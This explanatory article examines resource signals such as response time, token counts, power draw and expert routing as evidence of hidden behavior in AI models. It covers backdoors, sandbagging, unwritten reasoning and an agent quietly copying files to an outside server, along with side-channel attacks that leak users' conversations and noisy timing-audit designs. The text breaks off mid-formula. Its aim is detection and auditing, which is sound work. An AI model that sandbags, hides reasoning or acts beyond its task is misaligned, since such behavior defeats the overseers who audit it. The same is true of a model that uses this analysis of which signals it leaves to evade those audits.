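# Latency, token counts and other resource signals as evidence of hidden behavior in AI models

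## The signals, the hidden behaviors and who can observe what

An AI model takes a measurable time to produce an answer, the answer contains a countable number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the machines that compute it draw power and exchange data over a network. These by-products are *resource signals*. Researchers study them, together with the numbers a model computes internally, as possible evidence of behavior that the model's words conceal: a planted backdoor, deliberate underperformance on a test, reasoning that the model never writes down, or work that nobody asked for. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers call a by-product a *side channel* if it reveals information that the system's designers did not mean to disclose.

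### Two precedents from computer security

In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package for Linux. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), gives timings for a failed login over ssh, the standard program for remote access. The login took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was present and 0.807 seconds after. The program that requested the login used the same 0.2 seconds of processor time in both runs, so it spent the extra half-second waiting for the server. On the server, the malicious code was searching tables of function names in memory so that it could replace a function that helps check login keys.

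Freund noticed the xz backdoor while running small benchmarks, not out of annoyance at a slow login, as the popular version has it. Commenting as andresfreund (2024) under *A backdoor in xz* on the Linux news site LWN, Freund described wanting the machine quiet for the benchmarks and seeing the ssh server use a surprising amount of processor time on logins that failed immediately. A profiler (a tool that shows where a program spends its time) traced the load to the compression library but could not match it to any named function. Freund then remembered an odd complaint from a memory checker some weeks before, and wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences."

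Reading the public source code would not have been enough to find the backdoor. One part existed only in the packaged release files, and most of it was scrambled and stored among the test data. The backdoor also stayed idle under some debugging tools, and the slowdown did not appear when Freund first started the server by hand. According to Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the discovery came only weeks before the code would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux.

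Chip designers faced a similar problem earlier. They often send a design to a factory they do not control, where someone could add a hardware Trojan, a small circuit that does nothing until a rare signal activates it. Ordinary function tests almost never produce that signal. In 2007, Agrawal and colleagues proposed building a statistical fingerprint of power consumption from a few chips known to be genuine, then testing the remaining chips against it. In power simulations, the method detected Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit.

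Chips from the same production line vary in power draw, and a very small Trojan adds too little to distinguish from this variation. A circuit that is negligible compared with the whole chip can still be large compared with one signal path. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, therefore timed signals along many separate paths, collecting 10,432 delays for each simulated chip. They caught every Trojan that altered the chip's signals, though each took up only 0.13 percent of the circuit. The method worked less well on a Trojan that only read the signals. An attacker can also deliberately exploit the variation between chips. *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* describes 40 manufactured chips with two Trojans that leaked a secret key while staying within normal manufacturing tolerances, where production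 tests could not detect them.

In both precedents, the investigators had advantages that an AI auditor may lack. Freund could time the same login without the bad library, and the chip testers could take some chips apart to confirm they were genuine. The xz backdoor and the chip Trojans also added code or circuitry, which takes extra time or power to run. Training a backdoor into a language model changes the values of numbers that the model multiplies anyway, so the hidden behavior doesn't have to slow any step.

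### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a long list of numbers and passes the result on. The *weights* are the numbers that training has fixed, and they stay the same from request to request. The *activations* are the numbers the layers compute from one input. A *forward pass* is one run through the whole stack. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) describes it as a computation repeated once for each layer, followed by a final stage that turns the result into a score for every possible next token. The serving software then samples one token according to those scores, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

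The prompt gets different treatment from the answer. As Gschwind, in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, explains, the machine can process all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, in a single step, but has to generate the tokens of the answer one at a time, since each depends on the one before. (A store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, saves it from recomputing the earlier text at every pass.) *Latency*, the elapsed time, accordingly has two parts. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) defines the *time to first token* as the wait from submitting a request to receiving its first output token, and the *time per output token* as the average interval between tokens after that. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

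$$T_{\text{total}} \approx T_{\text{first}} + (n-1)\,T_{\text{token}}.$$

With a first-token wait of 0.4 seconds and 0.02 seconds per token, a 300-token answer takes about 6.4 seconds. Nearly all of that time is proportional to the number of tokens, so a language model's response time is roughly a measure of its token count.

Power use follows the same two phases. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), reading the prompt keeps the processor fully busy and draws high power for a short time, while generation draws less power over many steps because the processor spends most of that phase fetching weights and cached results from memory. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) notes that, within generation, each step is a separate computation specific to its token and leaves distinct physical traces that someone close to the device can record.

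Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning, before the answer. Users mostly cannot read it. OpenAI states in its guide to reasoning models that the reasoning tokens are not visible through its API, that it bills them as output, and that a request may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The response includes the exact number. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes returning either a summary of the reasoning or no text while charging for the full length, so the billed count does not match the visible text. In the example above, 2,000 hidden tokens would increase the wait for the first visible word from 0.4 seconds to about 40.

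Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Token Inflation* that the provider itself reports the token count and customers have no independent way to check it.

### What investigators are looking for

A *backdoor* is behavior that a model has been trained to show only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase, a date or a type of user. An auditor who does not know the trigger may test the model for a long time without encountering it.

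*Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability on a test. It is mostly a concern on tests for dangerous capabilities, because a developer may release a model that underperforms on them with too few safeguards. A model might sandbag as a strategy of its own or because someone trained it to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studies the trained kind using *password-locking*, which means training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a certain string. Supplying the password then reveals what the model can really do. Password-locked models are examples of *model organisms*, which are models that researchers give a known hidden behavior in order to test detection methods. Sandbagging and backdoors can overlap, since a model that underperforms only when it meets a hidden trigger has a backdoor that causes sandbagging.

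*Unwritten reasoning* is computation that determines an answer but does not appear in the chain of thought. It takes place in the activations and leaves no transcript. It is different from the hidden reasoning tokens of commercial services, which the provider can read as text and which each require a forward pass.

The remaining behavior is work that an agent does without being asked and leaves out of its final report. *Agents* are models that act over many steps by running commands, calling other programs and reading the results. For instance, an agent may copy files to an outside server while repairing a program. The resource signals for this behavior are mostly outside the model, in processor load, network connections and the command log.

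Auditors sometimes uncover hidden behavior by questioning a model and reading its answers. But training shapes a model's words most directly, and anyone who trains a model to hide something will train it to write innocuous text. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to be loyal to a particular party. When auditors did not know whom the loyalty served, five techniques that used only the models' outputs detected none of them, even if the auditors knew what condition activated the loyalty.

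The main appeal of resource signals is that a model does not generate them directly, as it generates text. Its running time, for example, depends on the number of passes and on the hardware. This advantage is weak for token counts, because training that shapes what a model writes also shapes how much it writes. It looks stronger for activations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that a developer would find many layers of activations harder to fake than a single output, but in its own experiments, audits improved only marginally as access increased.

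### Who can observe what

Most people who might want these signals cannot observe most of them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined case. A financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. A regulator sees only inputs, outputs and timing, and has to infer the rest (*black-box* access). The firm has logs, prompts and a record of the assistant's actions, but cannot inspect the model's internals (*grey-box*). The model's owner can examine its weights, activations and training data (*white-box*).

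For resource signals, a slightly different division of observers is more useful: the outside user, the server operator, and the holder of the weights. In this table, the operator runs the machines and the serving software but does not inspect the model's internals.

| Signal | Outside user | Operator of the servers | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Yes, mixed with network delay and queues | Yes, measured at the machine | Yes, and can repeat the run on an idle machine |
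| Token counts | Visible text; hidden tokens only as the provider reports them | Yes, from the serving logs | Yes, when running the model |
| Text of the chain of thought | Often a summary or nothing | Yes, if the logs keep it | Yes, when running the model |
| Scores for the next token | Only if the provider returns them | If the serving software records them | Yes |
| Power and processor load | No | Yes | Only on its own machines |
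| An agent's commands and network traffic | Only what passes through the user's own systems | Yes, for whatever runs on its servers | Only with the deployment's logs |
| Activations | No | No | Yes, by running the model again |

The same company often fits both right-hand columns. The financial firm in the example falls between the first two columns, since it has its agent's logs but no power measurements from the model's servers. An investigator who has the weights may still lack other evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that real access is often fragmented, and that an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the prompts that set up the system.

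Another drawback of activations as evidence is that they stay in memory only briefly and operators rarely store them. An investigator who wants the activations from an incident last month has to reconstruct the input, run the model again, and hope that neither the model nor the environment it runs in has changed.

The terms for levels of access are not settled, which matters when reading an audit report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for limited access to the model's internals, including next-token scores and some activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's grey-box investigator does not have this access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the leading companies' models often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

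### Error rates and AUROC

A test for hidden behavior can miss a model that has the behavior or flag one that doesn't, and Taylor and colleagues include avoiding both errors in their definition of detection. The *true-positive rate* is how often the test flags a case that has the behavior. The *false-positive rate* is how often it flags a case that doesn't.

Suppose an auditor has nine models and knows that four contain a backdoor. For each, the auditor measures how much longer it takes over suspicious prompts than over ordinary ones. The figures are invented:

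| Models | Extra delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Four with a backdoor | 90, 80, 60, 30 |
| Five without | 70, 50, 40, 20, 10 |

If the auditor flags every model with a delay of 60 milliseconds or more, the test catches three of the four backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, for a true-positive rate of 75 percent and a false-positive rate of 20 percent. Lowering the cutoff to 30 milliseconds catches all four backdoored models but also flags three clean ones, which raises the false-positive rate to 60 percent.

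Since both rates change with the cutoff, researchers often report a single number that does not depend on it, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a random case with the hidden behavior a higher score than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example has four backdoored models and five clean ones, which make 20 pairs. The backdoored models at 90 and 80 each score higher than all five clean models, the one at 60 scores higher than four, and the one at 30 scores higher than two. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80.

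The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are among the models tested, so none of these numbers gives that probability. A test with a decent AUROC can still be of little use at the cutoff an auditor needs. To avoid any false accusations among these nine models, an auditor would have to set the cutoff above 70 milliseconds, and would then miss half of the backdoors.

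## Where a hidden behavior can change time, tokens or power, and where it cannot

An auditor has to know which parts of the response time depend on what the model is computing before treating a slow answer as evidence of hidden behavior. In the simplest design, almost none do. The exceptions come mainly from techniques providers add to make models cheaper to run.

### The cost of one answer

The wait for the first token has two parts, queueing and reading the prompt. With these separated, the response time for a prompt of $m$ tokens and an answer of $n$ tokens, including any hidden reasoning, is roughly

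$$T = T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{read}}(m) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} t_i .$$

Here $t_i$ is the time for each later token, which can vary. For an outside user, network delay can count as part of the queue.

Models take little time to read each prompt token. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, timed four commercial models on long prompts with reasoning switched off. Adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt increased the time by between 0.07 seconds (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 0.22 seconds (Claude Opus 5). The increase grew with prompt length on the two GPT models and stayed nearly constant on the two Claude models.

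For the work behind each written token, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the number of arithmetic operations in a forward pass as

$$C \approx 2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d_{\text{model}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights). The factor of two in the first term is there because, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The second term is the cost of looking back at earlier text. It depends on the number of layers, the number of tokens so far, and the length of the list of numbers that passes between layers.

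A model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations per token. If it has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, looking back at 10,000 tokens of earlier text adds about 13 billion more. These counts don't depend on what the tokens mean. A *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token, multiplies the same matrices by a list of the same length whether the next word is honest or deceptive.

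Because fetching weights takes up most of the writing phase, the time per token is approximately, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026),

$$t \approx \frac{\text{bytes of all weights}}{\text{memory bandwidth}} .$$

At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. Hardware that reads 7 terabytes a second can read the whole model in 0.02 seconds. At one full read per token, that gives 50 tokens a second.

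If this model writes 50 extra tokens of reasoning that the user never sees, it needs 50 more passes, which add one second. If it instead works out a scheme during the passes it already makes for its visible answer, the scheme adds no time, because the weights that carry it out are among the 70 billion that the hardware reads for every token anyway. The scheme can then change the total time only by making the answer longer or shorter.

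The values of the numbers being multiplied could in principle also affect run time. Some specialized chips skip multiplications by zero, although *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard software for GPUs, the processors that run most large models, generally does not. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews measurements of large matrix multiplications on one NVIDIA GPU, the A100. In one experiment, matrices of random numbers ran about 4 percent slower than matrices filled with fixed values. In another, the matrix size was chosen so that the chip would not slow itself down to limit power, and average run times for different values agreed to within microseconds. The activations behind an honest sentence and a deceptive one are both irregular, so any difference in run time between them should be far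 smaller than the difference between constant and random matrices.

Other people's requests matter much more. A server usually writes answers for many users in the same pass, so that it fetches the weights once for all of them. Schreiber explains in *Inference Performance from First Principles* that each user's tokens arrive more slowly as this batch grows, because the hardware also has to load every request's stored context. Real systems reach only 20 to 50 percent of theoretical peak throughput, according to *Inference Arithmetic*, an engineer's guide. The formulas are good for predicting which terms a behavior can change, but the actual time per token has to be measured on the server in question.

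### Where content does change the cost

Commercial services rarely run the plain design. The table lists the main ways a request's content can affect the time, tokens or power it uses. The last column is an inference from each mechanism, and a signal that could exist may still be too small to measure.

| Source of variation | How content changes the cost | Who can see it | What could show there |
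|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Each extra token needs more computing | User, roughly, from elapsed time; operator exactly | Hidden reasoning tokens; a backdoor or sandbagging that changes answer length |
| Speculative decoding | A small model drafts and the large one checks, so predictable text is faster | User, from uneven gaps; operator, from the share of drafts accepted | A backdoor that makes the large model write text the small one did not expect |
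| Prompt caching | The server reuses its work on an opening it has read before | User, from the first wait; operator | Instructions that someone has secretly added to the prompt |
| Expert routing | The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks | Operator; sometimes another program on the same machine | A backdoor that activates unusual sub-networks |
| Early exit or repeated layers | The model spends fewer or more layers on a token | User, from the gaps; operator | Unwritten reasoning |
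| Tool calls | Writing stops while another program runs | User, as a pause; whoever runs the tools, in full | Unrequested work by an agent |
| Added classifiers | A separate model screens the prompt or answer | User, as a delay; operator | Nothing in the main model, though the delay can look suspicious |
| Switching models | The service passes some requests to another model | User, as a change of speed; operator | Substitution by the provider, which can look like sandbagging |

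### Token counts

Elapsed time can reveal the length of an answer even to someone with no access to the service. In *PAGE404* (2026), the run time of Google's Gemma 3 1B model rose linearly with the number of tokens over 20 prompts. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect from a neighboring GPU. The attacker rents one GPU in a server while a victim runs a language model on another, and repeatedly times reads of its own memory. These reads slow down while the victim's model is generating text because both GPUs share a memory controller.

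The attacker could use the length of each slowdown to rank the victim's answers by token count almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. The attacker could also tell refusals from ordinary answers with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, where guessing would score 0.5. The whole procedure failed on about a third of fresh runs. One production serving setup, which moved its data in short bursts, did not leak.

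The attack on refusals detects short answers, so it works only if the model refuses briefly. Token counts also don't reveal sandbagging if the deliberately wrong answer is of normal length.

Answers often differ in length for reasons unrelated to hidden behavior. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an earlier attack that infers the language of an answer from response time, which works because some languages typically need more tokens than others. An auditor who compares a suspected trigger in Russian with control prompts in English could mistake this difference for evidence of a backdoor.

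Some attacks are designed to increase a model's resource use. Gu and colleagues survey methods that make a model do far more computation than a request needs, for example by inducing tens of thousands of reasoning tokens from one ordinary-looking prompt. An attacker can plant such behavior by poisoning the training data or altering the weights. The final answer may still be correct, so an auditor who checks only answers could miss the behavior, but a token count would expose it directly.

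### Speculative decoding

A large model writes one token at a time, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them together. The server keeps the draft up to the first rejection, and the large model then supplies the next token. The method doesn't change the distribution of possible outputs, so the text doesn't show whether it was used.

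Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, set out the mathematics. If the small model gives token $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and the large model gives it $p(v)$, the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token is

$$r = \sum_v \min\{p(v), q(v)\} ,$$

which is the overlap between the two models' predictions. If the small model gives "yes" 90 percent and "no" 10 percent, and the large model gives them 60 and 40, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. For a draft of four tokens with the same chance of acceptance at each position, each pass of the large model yields on average

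$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + r^4$$

tokens. That is 3.36 tokens when $r$ is 0.8 and 1.94 when $r$ is 0.5. A 300-token answer then needs about 89 passes in the first case and 155 in the second, although the token count is identical.

Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that this kind of content-dependent timing was visible in commercial services. They sent GPT-4 easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. They timed only the first 100 tokens of each answer, and every answer was longer than that, so length could not explain the result. The June 2023 version took equally long on both. A preview of its successor was 10 percent faster on the easy requests, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on them. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI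 had introduced.

They then tested what an eavesdropper could learn from encrypted network traffic alone. They could tell from the gaps between packets, with 94.7 percent accuracy, whether GPT-3.5 was listing the first 50 numbers or 50 random ones. The same attack on Claude 3 Opus at first reached only 60 percent, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Accuracy rose to 100 percent after they estimated the number of tokens from packet size. On open-source systems, they could distinguish conversations about medicine from those about programming in 89.5 to 99.8 percent of cases after several exchanges.

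Later attacks depend less on timing. In speculative decoding, when the large model accepts more of a draft, the server sends more tokens at once and the packet is bigger. Server load does not disturb packet sizes the way it disturbs timing. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used the sequence of packet sizes to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. Accuracy ranged from 77.6 to 100 percent across four versions of speculative decoding. With more random sampling, the lowest accuracy was 24 percent, well above the 2 percent expected from guessing. When the attacker knew only similar questions, accuracy fell to between 20 and 40 percent. *Whisper Leak* uses the whole pattern of packets in a streamed answer and does not rely on speculative decoding alone.

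All these attacks are ways to infer something about a user's conversation, and none is a test for hidden behavior in the model. But the same mechanism could be used to test for one kind of backdoor. If the small model learned to imitate the large one on ordinary text, a trigger that changes what the large model writes should lead to more rejected drafts. An operator could see this in the serving logs without knowing the trigger. The test would be weaker if the small model had also learned the backdoored behavior, which is a risk with drafting methods that use the large model's activations.

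Ordinary difficulty also has a large effect. Counting to 100 halved GPT-4's response time with no backdoor involved, so suspicious and control prompts would have to call for equally predictable text. An outsider can also cause rejections. Jones and colleagues added an optimized string to documents that a model was processing, and in the strongest case the large model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. Most of this slowdown disappeared when they required the answers to stay good.

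### Caches, experts and layers

Prompt caching affects only the wait for the first token. If a new prompt begins with text the server has recently processed, the server can reuse the stored results. In the simulation in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the first token took 5 milliseconds with a cached prompt and 50 without. An attacker who shares the cache can learn what another customer has sent by trying likely prompts and seeing which get a fast first token.

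Caching is mostly a source of error for an auditor, because a test prompt can run faster the second time for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior. It also helps conceal instructions secretly added to every prompt, since the server only has to process them in full once. Even without caching, the added instructions may be hard to notice. By Epoch AI's estimates for Claude Sonnet 5, an extra 1,000 tokens of instructions would add about 0.013 seconds to the wait before the response starts, while individual measurements varied by about 0.3 seconds.

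*Mixture-of-experts* models, which Schreiber calls the standard design, contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, uses 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. Because that number is fixed, a deceptive token again takes the same amount of arithmetic as an honest one. Only the choice of experts changes. If the experts are on different GPUs, that choice affects how much data the GPUs exchange and which of them are busy, though a batch of many users' tokens blurs the effect of any single request.

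Someone on the same machine can sometimes recover which experts a model used. *MoEcho* (2025) describes an attack on models that run on ordinary processors. The attacker pushes all the experts out of memory, waits while the model produces one token, and then times how long each expert takes to reload. The experts the model has just used are already back in memory, so they load quickly. In DeepSeekMoE, the attacker could correctly identify the six active experts out of 64 from these timings.

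In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct text from the record of which experts gpt-oss-20b chose. It recovered 91.2 percent of tokens in 32-token passages. They started from complete records and did not extract them from hardware. An operator already has access to such records and could check whether a suspected trigger activates experts that stay idle on similar prompts. But because expert choices reveal so much about the text, a detector trained on them may be picking up its topic instead of a hidden behavior.

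Some models vary the amount of work per token. In an *early-exit* model, a token can skip the remaining layers once the model's confidence is high enough. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, detected such exits on Intel server processors, whose matrix unit saves power by shutting down in stages when idle. Waking the unit can delay an instruction by up to 20,000 clock cycles, so a program on the same core can time its own instructions to find out whether a neighboring model has just used the unit.

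Timing revealed with more than 99 percent accuracy whether an early-exit image classifier had stopped early. Models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training, so Kalyanapu and colleagues used timing to guess whether an input had been in a language model's training data, with 81 percent accuracy. In this rare case, timing reveals the model's confidence, an internal state that the answer need not show. They also identified the chosen expert in a mixture-of-experts model every time, but the experts in that test differed in size, so the choice changed the amount of computation.

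Other designs run a token through the same layers several times. If the number of repetitions depends on the content, extra unwritten reasoning takes extra time. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a second run through all the layers would lengthen the gap before a token from about 0.02 seconds to 0.04. If the number is fixed, the time stays constant and so gives no information about the reasoning.

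### Tools, filters and substitute models

When an agent calls a tool, it stops writing until the tool finishes, then reads the output. An outside user who sees a long pause can infer that something ran, but identifying it requires the command log or network records.

Classifiers that screen for dangerous content can confound timing evidence in sandbagging tests. The questions on which a model has the most reason to underperform, such as those about weapons, are also the most likely to trigger extra screening, so a delay on them could come entirely from the classifier. An auditor with the operator's cooperation can turn the classifier off and repeat the test, but an outside user usually cannot tell whether the classifier or the model caused the delay.

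Silently switching models causes a similar confusion. A smaller model has fewer bytes to fetch, so on the same hardware a model a tenth of the size could generate text up to ten times as fast. If a service sends sensitive questions to such a model, its answers to them become faster and worse. From outside, the drop in quality looks like sandbagging, although the model under test never received the questions. The jump in speed is useful evidence against sandbagging.

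A provider can also change how it serves a model to all users at once. Carlini and Nasr learned the timing patterns of several models on one day and tried to use them over the following month. The patterns kept working for the Claude models, gradually lost accuracy for GPT-4, and abruptly became useless for GPT-3.5. They suspected that OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-3.5. A month-old baseline may therefore no longer match the current system.

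### Power, heat and electromagnetic emission

The values being multiplied affect power far more than time, because circuits use energy when bits switch. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran matrix multiplications of the same size on an A100 and found that power varied by up to 67 percent with the values in the matrices. Physical measurements can therefore contain information about a computation that timing does not. Researchers have used them to recover a model's architecture, its weights and the tokens it writes.

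In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) inferred a language model's architecture from a GPU's power and temperature. They took readings about seven times a second with a standard monitoring command that needs no administrator rights. From two-minute recordings, a classifier identified the model's family with 95 percent accuracy and its number of layers and attention heads (units that look back at earlier text) with 100 percent accuracy. NVIDIA responded that operators should disable these readings in security-sensitive settings. The method might catch a provider that substitutes a model with a different architecture, but it offers no obvious way to catch a backdoored copy, which has the same layers and heads as the clean original.

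Recovering weights takes much closer access. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer image-recognition network by placing an electromagnetic probe directly over the chip of a small NVIDIA computer. In an exploratory study of a language model on a desktop GPU, they also detected leakage from 100 centimeters away, through glass. In principle, an auditor could compare weights recovered this way with the originals to see whether someone had altered the model. That comparison is far easier with the weight files, and either way the auditor would still have to work out what an alteration does.

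*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* comes closest to reading a model's internal state from outside. The experiment used a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. Using readings from a probe against the circuit board, a classifier identified with 97.2 percent accuracy which of 50 sensitive words the model was writing. A second method estimated the 2,048 activations from which the model computes its scores for the next token. For words the method had not seen in training, the correct token ranked among the top 100 of about 128,000 candidates in 67 percent of cases. The estimated activations could also be used to roughly reconstruct what the prompt was about.

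None of these experiments tests whether a model is deceiving anyone. A probe trained to detect deception could perhaps run on activations recovered from electromagnetic traces, but any errors in the recovery would also affect its results. The Raspberry Pi attack needed 2,415 recordings for each of its 50 words, most of them for training, at a fixed processor speed and with a signal marking where the relevant computation began. An auditor who controls the machine can use software to read the same activations exactly.

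## Measuring time and token counts well enough to draw a conclusion

An auditor outside the company that serves a model usually has only two resource signals, elapsed time and the token count on the bill. Either can differ between two answers for many ordinary reasons, and most of the work in a timing experiment is ruling those out. The auditor also often cannot check the token count.

### A timing experiment, step by step

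Suppose an auditor suspects that a model does extra hidden reasoning whenever a prompt names a certain company.

1. State the hypothesis in a form that the measurements could contradict. "The model behaves oddly about this company" is too vague. "The wait for the first visible token is longer when the prompt names this company than when it names a comparable one" could turn out to be false. The null hypothesis is that the name makes no difference.

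2. Write a control for each suspect prompt that differs only in the suspected trigger. The two names should take up the same number of tokens and be about equally well known, since a model may reason longer about a company it knows little about. Each prompt should also open with a fresh random string, so that prompt caching doesn't speed up some runs.

3. Send suspect and control prompts interleaved in random order. If all the suspect prompts run in the morning and all the controls in the afternoon, a busier server in the morning will look like an effect of the trigger.

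4. Record both the client's time and the server's, if the service returns one. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, could get server times from more than half of the services they tested, often from undocumented fields in the response headers. A difference that appears only on the client's clock probably comes from the network. They also capped each answer at one token, so that the total response time was the wait for the first token. That trick would ruin the experiment described here, because the cap could cut off the reasoning.

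5. Choose the statistic, the cutoff, the number of runs and the rule for discarding outliers before looking at the data. An auditor who makes ten independent comparisons at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

6. Repeat the experiment on another day with new prompts and the same statistic. A real effect of the trigger should survive a change in server load, while an accident of one afternoon should not.

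### Where the noise comes from

In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) measured how far noise weakens the relationship between response time and token count. They ran four open models on their own hardware, one request at a time, and found a correlation of at least 0.987 for each. For GPT-4o, accessed through OpenAI's API, the correlation was 0.370. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so token count accounted for at least 97 percent of the variation in time on local hardware and about 14 percent over the API.

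The suspected causes included speculative decoding, network congestion and interference from other customers' requests. The local test had no other customers, so queues and batching did not affect it.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the noise in their timings of the GPT-4o service came from the servers rather than the network. With outliers excluded, network latency varied by roughly 30 percent, while the time per token varied more than twofold. To correct for the server noise, they sent the service a separate test request every minute from another network in the same city, and used the median of the last five to estimate its current speed. Over five days this worked better on average than a fixed profile of the service, and on the fifth day it raised their success rate by 6 percentage points.

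They aimed to spy on users. GPT-4o wrote longer explanations for one of two labels than for the other, so with the correction they could infer from response time and input length which label it had given a text, with 74.7 percent precision. An auditor who interleaves controls can make the same kind of correction without extra requests, because the controls measure the server's speed throughout the experiment.

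Hardware also adds variation. Gu and colleagues published the response times for several series of identical requests to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. In one series, the server recorded times from 0.033 to 0.426 seconds. Most responses took around 0.1 seconds, and the fastest came from a cache. Some of the slower responses contained slightly different numbers from the rest, possibly because a different type of GPU computed them. Times like these do not follow a bell curve. A single response of 0.426 seconds can shift the average of a small group, so it is safer to use a median or a test that compares the whole distribution.

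### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the noise relative to the shift that the auditor wants to find. For a comparison of two averages, the standard approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs in each group, $\delta$ is the shift and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the times. The two $z$ values are fixed by the error rates. They are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and 0.84 for 80 percent *power*, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift if it is real.

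Suppose the shift is 0.2 seconds, which is the time for ten hidden tokens at 0.02 seconds each. If the standard deviation is 1 second, the auditor needs

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 1^2}{0.2^2} = 392$$

runs per group. If it is 0.1 seconds, the formula gives about 4. (For such a small group the approximation is slightly optimistic, and an exact calculation gives 6.) A tenfold reduction in noise therefore saves about 99 percent of the runs, which is why an auditor who can use an idle machine should. Finding one extra token instead of ten would take about 39,200 runs per group at the higher noise level.

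Pairing helps if the two runs in a pair share much of their noise. If the auditor sends each suspect prompt and its control close together, in random order, both will run under roughly the same server load, and the difference between their times will vary less than either time alone. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two times, about 39 pairs can replace the 392 runs per group.

Testing many possible triggers increases the number of runs each test needs. An auditor with 20 candidate phrases can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less by testing each at a significance level of 0.25 percent (the Bonferroni correction). Each test then needs about 750 runs per group.

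The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Several hundred requests sent within ten minutes may all fall in one busy period, and they would then provide much less information than the same number of independent runs. A large experiment can also make a trivial difference statistically significant, so the auditor should report the size of the shift, converted to tokens, along with the p-value. A reliable difference of 2 milliseconds is a tenth of one token at the speed assumed here, so it can't come from an extra written token on every run.

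### Prompt caching: a clear result from noisy times

Gu and colleagues' audit of 17 API providers in September and October 2024 shows how much a well-designed timing test can establish. They checked which providers cached prompts and whether customers shared a cache, which could reveal one customer's prompts to another.

The researchers compared two procedures. To produce a cache miss, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. To attempt a cache hit, they sent one such prompt between 1 and 25 times, then timed another prompt that was either identical or shared its first 95 percent. They collected 250 times from each procedure in random order and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is

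$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right].$$

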